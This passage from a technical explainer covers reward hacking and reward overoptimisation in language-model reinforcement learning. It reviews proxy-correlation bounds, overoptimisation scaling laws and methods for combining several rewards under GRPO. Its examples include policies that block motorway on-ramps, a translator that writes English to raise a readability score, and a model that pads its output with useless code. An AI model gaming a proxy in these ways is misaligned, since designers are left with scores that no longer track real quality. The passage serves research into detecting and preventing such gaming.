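| 100 | 0.77 / 0.00 / 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 0.31 / 0.00 / 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No limit | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

In Gans's illustrative example, which is not based on measurements of a real model, true quality peaks near β = 29 and drops below its starting value at about β = 121. Gans gives the true quality at the start and in the limit, and the values between them follow from the formula.

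Training first moves probability from the second output to the first, and the proxy ranks these two correctly. Once the second output is nearly gone, training can raise the proxy only by moving probability from the first output to the third. By β = 30, the proxy has risen by about three-quarters of its total possible gain. As it gains the remaining 0.02, true quality falls by more than half, so true quality can drop sharply even after the proxy curve has almost levelled off.

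As β increases, expected true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and proxy score under the current policy. The expected proxy score changes at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy score, which is never negative. The correlation between quality and proxy score starts at 0.88 but is close to −1 by β = 100, because nearly all the probability is then on two outputs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

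### Correlation under a starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives another definition of reward hacking, based on a correlation that holds at first and then breaks down. It argues that designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they already know. The definition therefore requires a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions of a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

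In one simulation, a few self-driving cars helped regulate traffic, with average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But when the cars were trained to optimise speed, they blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely to join it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Laidlaw and colleagues' definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. For example, the search agent's rewards are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, and its true quality falls from 8 to 6. But 6 is still above the agent's starting quality of 5, so it has not hacked its reward under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

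They also derived a lower limit on the true reward. Let ΔT and ΔP be the gains in true and proxy reward over the reference policy, and let σ_T and σ_P be the standard deviations of those rewards under it. Then

ΔT/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's. It is calculated by squaring each new frequency, dividing by the old one, adding the results and subtracting 1. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does something that the reference policy rarely did.

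In Gans's example, χ² is about 0.95 at β = 30, and the formula guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.088; it actually rises by 0.119. At β = 200, the third output has gone from 2 to 69 per cent and χ² is about 23. The formula then allows true quality to fall by up to 0.20, and it actually falls by 0.19.

The formula leads to a penalised objective, in which training maximises the proxy's expected value minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − r²). The penalty is zero when the proxy is perfectly correlated, and λ is about 0.48σ_P when the correlation is 0.88. This objective avoids reward hacking but does not guarantee improvement, because the reference policy itself may maximise it.

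Language-model training currently penalises a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policies' action probabilities. It grows more slowly than χ² when a policy moves to previously rare behaviour. It can also stay small when slight changes in action lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, slightly lower insulin doses led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues compared both penalties in five settings and obtained the following true rewards (higher is better).

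| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every setting. The χ² penalty on occupancy did better than the usual penalty, though for the language model the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. That model gave single responses, for which penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent. The two can differ for agents that use tools over many turns. The table shows each penalty at its best strength, and finding that strength required knowing the true reward. A designer would also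 need some measurements of the true reward to calculate r.

### Overoptimisation curves for reward models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on the labels to serve as proxies, and then optimised GPT-3 models against those proxies.

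They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward R, set to zero at the start, followed one formula for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and another for reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the methods. Larger reward models had a smaller b for best-of-n sampling, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Once the gold reward falls below zero, the policy would count as reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues.

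Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. Both formulas describe a particular experimental setting and do not follow from the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues.

Random error in the proxy does not necessarily cause a fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy reward brings an expected gain in gold reward of

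Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, that is half a point. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overstate progress, but the gold reward still rises as the proxy does. The fall must therefore come from noise with a different distribution or from some other fault in the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model would keep favouring length after extra length stopped helping.

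They also found that a KL penalty did not increase the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their unpenalised policies to the end, so stopping sooner might have given part of the penalty's benefit.

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward and found that the formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

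More preference data delays the fall in true reward, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. A designer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M, because a larger K risks optimising the proxy's errors.

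They tested the role of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward and log M 99.0 per cent, so the two fit almost equally well. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. In these tests they selected or reweighted existing responses, as in Gans's example, and did not train a policy.

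### What an early rise can show

Early in training, a proxy that will later fail can look the same as one that will not. In the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, an initial rise in both the proxy and the true reward rules out only angles above 90° between them. Both rise whether the angle is 10° or 80°. The true reward rises almost six times as fast per unit of distance at 10° as at 80°, but a designer can see this only by measuring the true reward directly.

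Skalse and colleagues warn that simple behaviour with high true reward may appear early and lead designers to trust a proxy that later fails. They cite earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising.

A correlation measured on the current policy's outputs is more useful than one measured before training, because it determines the direction of the next small step, but it can still miss rare outputs. At the start of Gans's example, only about 15 per cent of groups of eight samples would contain the third output. The other 85 per cent would contain only outputs that the proxy ranks correctly. Checking agreement within a group at that stage would therefore usually reveal no problem, even though the proxy scores the worst output highest.

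Most of these results concern training on the proxy alone. An agent with auxiliary rewards usually also receives an answer reward, which can prevent the fall in true quality. Suppose the search agent receives 1 for each search plus w times the true quality of its answer. Once the budget is fully used, one more search adds 1 to the search bonus and subtracts w from the answer reward. The agent therefore does best to keep its four checks if w is greater than 1 and to drop them all if w is less than 1, even though part of its reward is for the true objective.

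## How several rewards combine in one training update

In the search example above, the agent kept its four checks when the weight w on answer quality was greater than 1. That calculation assumes that training maximises the weighted sum of the rewards. But GRPO standardises each sum against its group, so a reward's influence on the update depends on how much it varies within the group as well as on its assigned weight.

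### Four rollouts and two rewards

Suppose a search agent earns 1 for a correct answer and 1 for each relevant document it finds, up to three documents. Both rewards have a weight of 1. Four rollouts for the same question score as follows.

| Answer reward | Document reward | Sum | GRPO advantage | Total if each reward is standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.22 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.48 |
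| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.48 |

The sums have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82. GRPO makes the correct rollout with no documents less likely and the wrong rollout with three documents more likely. The other two rollouts both have a sum of 2, so their advantage is 0 even though only one is correct.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* how much information this can lose. With two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1, total rewards of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Each total is half the difference between them away from the mean, and the sample standard deviation is that difference divided by √2, so the size of the difference cancels. A rollout that earns both rewards therefore gets no larger advantage than one that earns a single reward. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for continuous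 rewards in *BalCapRL*. If the competing rollouts stay the same, a rollout's advantage depends only on the weighted sum of its rewards, not on how much each reward contributes.

The document reward dominates the example because it has the larger spread. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give the correlation between reward i and the advantage A:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

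Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. For example, two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. In the group above, the rewards also conflict, and the correlations with the advantage are −0.71 for the answer reward and 0.95 for the document reward.

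A designer could shrink the document reward by hand. A weight of 0.45 would give the two rewards equal spread in this group, but the next group would need a different weight. Small changes in weight may also have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. When they lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. They attribute this to difficulty, since the model can learn to keep answers short much faster than it can learn to get them right.

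### Standardising each reward before adding

*MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* both subtract each reward's group mean and divide by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. *GDPO* also rescales the totals across the training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. After this normalization, if K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale.

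In the example, the correct rollout with one document now has the highest total, but the wrong rollout with three documents still scores above the correct rollout with none. Each reward has a correlation of only 0.23 with the total because the two rewards conflict. Standardisation gives them equal influence, but a designer usually wants correctness to take priority.

*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) uses the same remedy for image classification, on the grounds that a format reward can reach its maximum early and dilute the accuracy reward. This dilution can only happen while some rollouts in a group still fail the format check, because subtracting the group mean removes a reward that every rollout earns.

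Ichihara and colleagues tested the remedy on translation from English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and a readability score. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 but its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing English. In a parallel run with another model, readability had the larger standard deviation throughout, as the formula would predict for the dominant reward. When they standardised the rewards separately, the Llama model reached 0.69 on readability and 0.66 on BLEURT. A language model not used in training preferred this model's translations to the original model's 68.8 per cent of the time, while it preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original's 35.6 per cent of the time.

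In translation into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO training, compared with 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. The researchers also tried GRPO with a penalty for text in the wrong language. This lowered the share of such outputs to 1.2 per cent and raised GRPO's win rate over the original model to 71.5 per cent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0. Fixing the faulty reward therefore brought most of the benefit, but the designer had to know what the fault was.

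Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. In an instruction-following test, one reward came from a model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter equally, but acknowledge that equal weights are a poor choice when safety, for example, should take priority over style.

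Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call tools averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It formatted 80.7 per cent of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. In mathematics, another model of that size scored 29.8 per cent on AIME before training, but 91.5 per cent of its answers exceeded the length limit. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4 per cent, while accuracy after GRPO was 23.1 per cent.

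Another variant keeps the summed reward but does not divide by its standard deviation. The advantages are then twice as large when the totals are 0 and 2 as when they are 0 and 1. In the tool-use experiment, however, the model trained this way never learned the required format, and none of its test outputs were correctly formatted.

### When every answer is right

Standardising each reward separately does not help when all the rollouts in a group are correct. The answer reward then gives no signal, so the auxiliary rewards alone determine which rollouts the update reinforces.

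The declared weight offers little protection here, even under ordinary GRPO. Suppose each correct rollout receives 1 + λbᵢ, where bᵢ is its auxiliary score and λ is the weight. The advantage is

Aᵢ = (λbᵢ − λ × mean(b)) / (λ × std(b)) = (bᵢ − mean(b)) / std(b)

The weight cancels, so λ = 0.001 gives almost the same advantages as λ = 1. They differ slightly only because training software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

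In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) encountered this effect with an auxiliary weight of 0.1. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems without reference answers, rewarding agreement with the group's most common answer. An auxiliary score based on the model's token-by-token uncertainty ranked the rollouts that agreed. The score could change a reward by at most 0.05, but in unanimous groups this became a full-sized advantage. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5 per cent without the auxiliary score, 26.0 with random scores in its place and 27.6 with the real scores. The 95 per cent interval for the gain over random scores ran from −0.06 to 2.54 percentage points, so the auxiliary score may have added little beyond the variation it created in unanimous groups.

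A designer can restore a training signal to groups whose rollouts are all correct without ranking the correct answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial samples with zero reward. Adding one such sample to a group of eight correct rollouts gives each of the eight an advantage of 0.33. More artificial samples would increase the advantage, but the paper reports that larger advantages do not improve performance.

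### A shortfall of one hundredth

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, calculate how costly a trivial auxiliary difference can become under GDPO. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct. Seven have the same auxiliary score and the eighth scores 0.01 less. The eighth is 7/8 × 0.01 below the mean, and the standard deviation is 0.01/√8. Its standardised score is therefore

−(7/8 × 0.01) / (0.01/√8) = −7/√8 ≈ −2.47

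The 0.01 cancels, so a shortfall of 0.5 would have the same effect. The answer reward adds nothing, and the rollout's total is −2.47.

Suppose a second group has four correct rollouts with full auxiliary scores and four wrong ones with auxiliary scores of 0. Each reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.53, so a wrong rollout's normalized score is −0.935 on each reward and −1.87 in total. The correct answer that fell 0.01 short in the first group gets a lower total than a wrong answer in this one.

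The comparison is somewhat unfair because standardisation penalises a lone low score more than each of four low scores. If only one of eight rollouts were wrong, it would score −2.47 on each reward and −4.95 in total. Even then, the shortfall of 0.01 would get half the penalty of a wrong answer. Ordinary GRPO has the same problem, giving −2.47 in the first group and only −0.94 in the second, because it standardises the sum once.

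To see how this affects training, Leng and colleagues used GDPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. The answer reward was binary for mathematics and graded for the other tasks. For code, it was the share of tests a program passed. Every task also had a length reward, and writing had a second auxiliary reward from a trained reward model. A gate capped a failing response's auxiliary reward at its answer reward. All reward weights were 1.

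They measured the cosine between the standardised auxiliary and answer scores, which works here like a correlation within groups. They also measured the share of the auxiliary signal that conflicted with the answer reward's ranking. To do this, they changed the auxiliary scores as little as possible until no response with a better answer had a lower auxiliary score than one with a worse answer. The conflicting share is the fraction of the auxiliary scores' sum of squares that this change removes.

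| Auxiliary reward | Cosine, first 20 steps | Cosine, last 20 steps | Against the order, first 20 steps | Against the order, last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, length | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Code, length | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Instruction following, length | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Writing, length | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Writing, reward model | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

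The gate produces part of the agreement in mathematics, because a wrong answer receives 0 on both rewards. On writing tasks, more than half of each auxiliary signal went against the answer reward's ranking by the end of training. That share would be about 0.75 in groups of eight if the auxiliary score were unrelated to the answer reward, so these rewards had lost much of their connection to it, but not all.

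The two kinds of agreement described earlier diverged for the reward-model score for writing. During training, the score's average over passing responses rose along with the average answer reward, so the trends agreed. But within-batch agreement weakened, with the score's cosine with the answer reward falling from 0.67 to 0.15. A log of only the averages would not have shown this decline.

When Leng and colleagues repeated the training with every auxiliary weight set to 0, the mathematics score rose by 7.9 points and the writing score fell by 5.3. Mathematics improved most even though its auxiliary reward had the highest cosine. By the end of the original run, every response was correct in 16 per cent of the mathematics groups used in the update, and only the length reward differed between responses in those groups. In writing, the auxiliary rewards seem to have captured something that the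 benchmarks measure and the answer reward does not, because the run without them earned more answer reward in training but scored lower on the benchmarks.

### Making the auxiliary follow the answer

CONCUR keeps the auxiliary rewards but changes their standardised scores before adding them to the rest. It replaces the scores with the closest ones that meet two conditions, an operation called a projection. A response with a higher answer reward cannot have a lower auxiliary score, and responses with the maximum answer reward must have equal auxiliary scores.

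CONCUR first averages the auxiliary scores of all responses with full marks. It then goes through the responses in order of answer reward, and wherever a better answer has a lower auxiliary score than a worse one, it replaces the conflicting auxiliary scores with their average. The following example shows this for a group of four responses.

| Answer reward | Raw auxiliary score | Standardised score | After averaging full marks | Final score |
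|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.63 | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.26 | −0.32 | 0.11 |

After the first step, the response with an answer reward of 0.8 still has a higher auxiliary score than the two perfect ones, so the second step averages all three scores. CONCUR does not standardise the final scores again, because that would restore the signal to full size. When every response in a group is correct, all the auxiliary scores become 0, and the shortfall of 0.01 is no longer penalised.

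For mathematics, this nearly removes the length reward. In a mixed group, the auxiliary reward only multiplies the gap between right and wrong answers by a factor between 1 and 2. It no longer favours a short correct answer over a long one, and the average length reward of correct answers fell during training. A designer who wants concise solutions to easy problems would lose the incentive the length reward was meant to provide.

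Some auxiliary rewards may rank perfect answers usefully, so a second version, CONCUR-A, drops the equal-score condition for auxiliary rewards that pass a test. The test uses pairs of passing responses (answer reward of at least 0.5) whose answer rewards differ. A pair counts +1 if the auxiliary reward ranks it the same way as the answer reward, −1 if it ranks it the opposite way, and 0 if the auxiliary scores are tied. The average over these pairs is the group's agreement. The group above has five such pairs, because the two perfect answers have equal answer rewards. The auxiliary reward agrees on two and disagrees on three, so the agreement is −0.2.

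CONCUR-A averages the agreement over all groups since the start of training. It marks an auxiliary reward as trusted once there are at least 61 readings and the average is more than two standard errors above zero. Right-or-wrong answers give no readings because all passing responses have the same answer reward, so the mathematics length reward can never meet this condition.

Average agreement was small in the original GDPO run: 0.058 for the writing reward model, 0.015 for instruction following, 0.003 for code and −0.036 for writing length. As readings accumulate, the standard error shrinks, until the rule tests little more than whether the average is positive. With Qwen3-8B-Base, an agreement of 0.011 was enough for CONCUR-A to trust the code length reward at 97 per cent of steps, and its code score was 2.4 points below that of CONCUR-T, the version that always applies both conditions. The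 rule also assumes that an auxiliary reward that ranks imperfect answers correctly will rank perfect ones correctly. The readings cannot test this assumption because the answer reward gives all perfect answers the same score.

### Results and limits of CONCUR

Leng and colleagues trained three models and averaged their scores over 15 benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO without auxiliaries | CONCUR-T | CONCUR-A |
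|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.68 | 54.31 | 56.66 | 58.69 | 58.80 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.90 | 58.35 | 60.52 | 64.01 | 63.17 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 55.26 | 53.89 | 57.83 | 59.13 | 59.35 |

Both versions scored higher than all seven existing methods in the comparison, the best of which reached 54.68, 58.35 and 56.71. Training without the auxiliary rewards also beat all seven. GDPO did worse than GRPO on two of the three models, so its earlier advantage did not carry over to this mixture of tasks.

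A version with only the ordering condition raised GDPO's writing score by at least 4.5 points on every model but did not change how mathematics rollouts were scored. Adding the condition on full marks raised the mathematics score by at least another 6.6 points. Halving every auxiliary weight under GDPO helped much less, raising the average by 0.3 points for the smaller Qwen model, 0 for the larger one and 1.8 for OLMo.

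The writing results depend partly on the judge. The same language model graded writing in training and on the benchmarks. Under a second judge, both versions of CONCUR still beat all seven other methods on writing for the Qwen models, but fell behind five of the seven for OLMo. OLMo also scored higher on mathematics and code when trained without the auxiliary rewards than with either version of CONCUR.

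All this evidence comes from one mixture of tasks, with four length rewards and one reward model. None of the tasks required an agent to search or use tools over many turns. The ordering condition also gives absolute priority to any difference in the answer reward. If a judge gives two essays 0.80 and 0.81, the auxiliary reward can never favour the lower-scoring essay, even if the difference is noise. Leng and colleagues recognise that this priority is wrong when a designer would let an auxiliary reward outweigh a small difference in the answer reward, and that the auxiliary rewards will follow a judge's mistakes.

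### The process reward already inside GRPO

Training without auxiliary rewards can still provide a step-level signal. Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO with only an answer reward is equivalent to training with a particular process reward. When several rollouts begin with the same text, that text effectively receives their average answer reward.

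In the earlier group, the rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages were 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first two rollouts begin with the same search query and then diverge, the update pushes the query's tokens up by 1.5 and down by 0.5, an average of 0.5 per rollout. A process reward of 0.5 for the query, the average answer reward of the two rollouts, gives the same result, because (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5. So although GRPO gives each rollout a single advantage, the combined update can still treat a shared opening differently from what follows.

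The proof assumes one update per batch of rollouts and gives every token in the group equal weight in that update, whereas the original GRPO averages over each response first. The process reward differs from the answer reward only if some rollouts share an opening. Sullivan and Koller found such overlap in 99.8 per cent of groups of six rollouts when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. That figure counts any overlap, even a few words, but the shared portion grew during training.

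The implicit process reward can also make a good opening less likely. In one example, the best of six rollouts earns 1 but shares its first three tokens with two rollouts that earn 0. The average reward for that opening is 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so the update lowers the opening's probability, and the effect is tripled because three rollouts share it. The proposed correction divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 48.4 to 55.8 per cent without a KL penalty, and from 53.9 to 57.4 per cent with one. For a small Llama model, it helped without the penalty but made little difference with it.

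The theorem holds for any reward given to a whole rollout, including a sum of answer and auxiliary rewards. If the designer adds a bonus for longer reports, a search query that tends to lengthen reports receives part of that bonus, even if it does not improve the answer. Two rollouts share credit only up to the point where their text first differs, even if they ask the same question in different words, so this process reward cannot pool credit for a good search strategy that the agent expresses in several ways.

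## Training runs in which process and answer rewards rise together

In CONCUR's writing results, the average process and answer rewards rose together while agreement within groups weakened. The two rewards also rose together in another writing experiment, which included enough other measurements to test what the rise means.

### A model that revises its drafts

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *R²-Write* that reasoning helps language models much less with writing than with mathematics. The reasoning version of one Qwen3 model scored 73.9 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, while the version that answers directly scored 24.6. On WritingBench, which has more than 1,200 writing tasks, the two versions scored 79.1 and 78.2. In the writing tasks, the models planned a lot but rarely checked or went back over their work.

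The researchers therefore taught a model to criticise and revise its own drafts. To make training examples, one language model wrote a draft, a second scored it against a rubric, and the first used the feedback to write a reflection and a new draft. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the score. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with two rewards.

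A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, sets the answer reward, Rₐ, by comparing the final text with a strong reference text. The reward is 1 if the final text is better, 0.5 if the two are equally good and 0 if the final text is worse.

For the process reward, Rₚ, the same judge looks at every passage in the reasoning where the model names a problem and proposes a change. A passage scores +1 if the problem is real, the change fits the rubric and the final text carries it out. If any of these fails, the passage scores −1. With K passages, the process reward is their average:

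Rₚ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

The total reward is

R = αRₐ + (1 − α)Rₚ if Rₐ > 0

R = Rₐ otherwise

Good reflections are rewarded only when Rₐ > 0, which requires the final text to be at least as good as the reference. Liu and colleagues give α as 0.25, which leads to these totals.

| Final text compared with the reference | All reflections sound | Half sound | None sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
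| Equal | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Worse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate stops good reflections from raising the reward of a text that loses to the reference, but with this weighting, a text that wins after unsound reflections still earns less than one that loses. The paper may have swapped the weights, since it describes α as controlling the weight of process supervision. If the process reward had a weight of 0.25, every text that passed the gate would earn more than any that failed.

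Averaging over passages also creates an incentive to reflect less often. A single sound reflection earns 1, while seven sound reflections and one unsound one together earn 0.75. This is consistent with the result that reasoning was about 20 per cent shorter with the process reward than without it.

Training used PPO for 400 steps, with 32 responses in each batch. PPO compares each response's reward with a prediction from a second network instead of with the rewards of a group of responses to the same prompt. The process, answer and total rewards all rose throughout training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the process reward led to more coherent reasoning, "which in turn leads to higher-quality outputs." The total reward is calculated from the other two, so its rise adds no evidence for that conclusion.

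Better evidence comes from a run with the same starting model and no process reward.

| Training | WritingBench | Report quality, DeepResearch Gym | Reflection quality on WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 80.71 | 7.19 | 0.586 |
| Then answer reward only | 82.22 | 7.46 | 0.660 |
| Then answer and process rewards | 83.80 | 7.80 | 0.805 |

The process reward added 1.58 points on WritingBench, slightly more than the 1.51 that reinforcement learning had added without it. WritingBench has its own grading model, so the gain doesn't depend on the judge that supplied the training rewards. On a translation benchmark, accuracy rose from 23.16 to 23.50 with the process reward, but fluency and appropriateness each fell by less than 0.1. The paper gives one score per method and no estimate of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The process reward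 probably improved this model's writing modestly.

### Three other patterns

*All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to answer questions about long conversations. The agent can search the history, add a note, skip the search results or stop. A reward model scores every action. The total reward averages these scores within each type of action and then across types, so that many searches cannot outweigh a single decision to stop. During training, the scores for searching, extraction (adding or skipping) and stopping all rose.

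Unlike the writing model, this agent received no answer reward, so the three curves show only that different process scores rose together. One reward model produced all three scores in a single pass over each whole rollout, so a fault in that model could raise all of them.

The researchers measured answers separately by having a fixed language model answer questions from the agent's notes. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, it reached an F1 of 61.0, compared with 55.8 for the base model. The trained agent also found more of the annotated evidence. These results support the process reward better than the training curves do. However, the reward model receives the reference answer and the annotated evidence when it scores an action, so its scores already include much of the information needed for a right answer. The result may not carry over to a judge given only the agent's reasoning.

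Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, trained a vision model that can write code to crop, rotate or enhance an image and to do calculations. Its reward is

R = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

A larger model assigns the consistency reward by checking whether the answer follows from the last 500 characters of the reasoning. The formula multiplies this reward by the result reward, so it counts only when the answer is correct. The average result reward rose from about 0.5 to 0.7 and the consistency reward from 0.15 to nearly 0.35.

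Across several benchmarks, the model averaged 63.6 with only result and format rewards and 65.7 with the consistency reward added. A reward for the general quality of the reasoning used the same judge model as the consistency reward but lowered the average to 62.9. Zhang and colleagues describe the quality score as subjective and easy to "hack". A reward for code that runs led the model to write code it didn't need, including blocks that contained only comments. All three rewards had the same gate, so the gate can't explain why the consistency reward worked best.

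In the third pattern, one reward stops rising. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, trained agents to operate software from screenshots, with a format reward for correctly structured output and an accuracy reward for the right action, click position and typed text. The format reward levelled off early, and after that most of the differences in reward between rollouts came from accuracy. The two curves then stop moving together, which is harmless because the model has already learned the format.

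A 3-billion-parameter model scored higher when format had a lower weight in the reward. It averaged 49.75 on two benchmarks with weights of 0.2 for format and 0.8 for accuracy, 47.72 with equal weights, and 46.48 with the weights reversed. Because training used GRPO, any real effect of the weights must have come from groups in which some rollouts still failed the format check. Such groups were probably most common early in training.

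### What else can produce a joint rise

A model that becomes more capable overall may improve on both scores even if the process reward has no effect. In the writing experiment, reflection quality rose from 0.586 to 0.660 with the answer reward alone, about a third of the rise with both rewards. Some of the rise in the process score would therefore probably have happened without a process reward. Plotting the answer reward from both runs together would show whether the process reward made answers improve faster.

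Process and answer rewards can also rise together because a shared judge makes the same mistake in both. In *R²-Write*, DeepSeek-V3.1 assigns both rewards using the same rubrics. If it overrates specific detail, texts with more invented detail will beat the reference more often, and it will rate reflections that suggest adding detail as sound. In one of the paper's examples, a revised plan for a shopping centre's anniversary adds a target interaction rate of 30 per cent and compares it with an unsourced "industry benchmark" of 15 to 25 per cent. A judge could easily take this for an improvement.

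Liu and colleagues had three experts review the judge's rubric scores for 100 texts, and the experts agreed with 92 per cent of the scores. But the texts came from a model that had not been trained against this judge, so the check gives little evidence of how accurately the judge scores texts from a model that has. The experts also did not review the judge's pairwise verdicts or its scores for reflections.

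The run may also have ended before the rewards diverged. In Karwowski and colleagues' geometric analysis, a flawed proxy and the true reward can rise together until training reaches a boundary. The writing run used only 12,800 responses, and its settings imply that the learning rate was still increasing for the first 160 of the 400 steps. No number of steps is safe in general, since a model can start exploiting one reward within 50 steps and another only after thousands. A run is more informative if it continues well after the process reward levels off.

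### How a gate can lift the process curve

With a gate, the process curve depends on what the log does with failed rollouts. Suppose it records their process reward as zero. The average is then

logged process reward = pass rate × average process quality among passing rollouts

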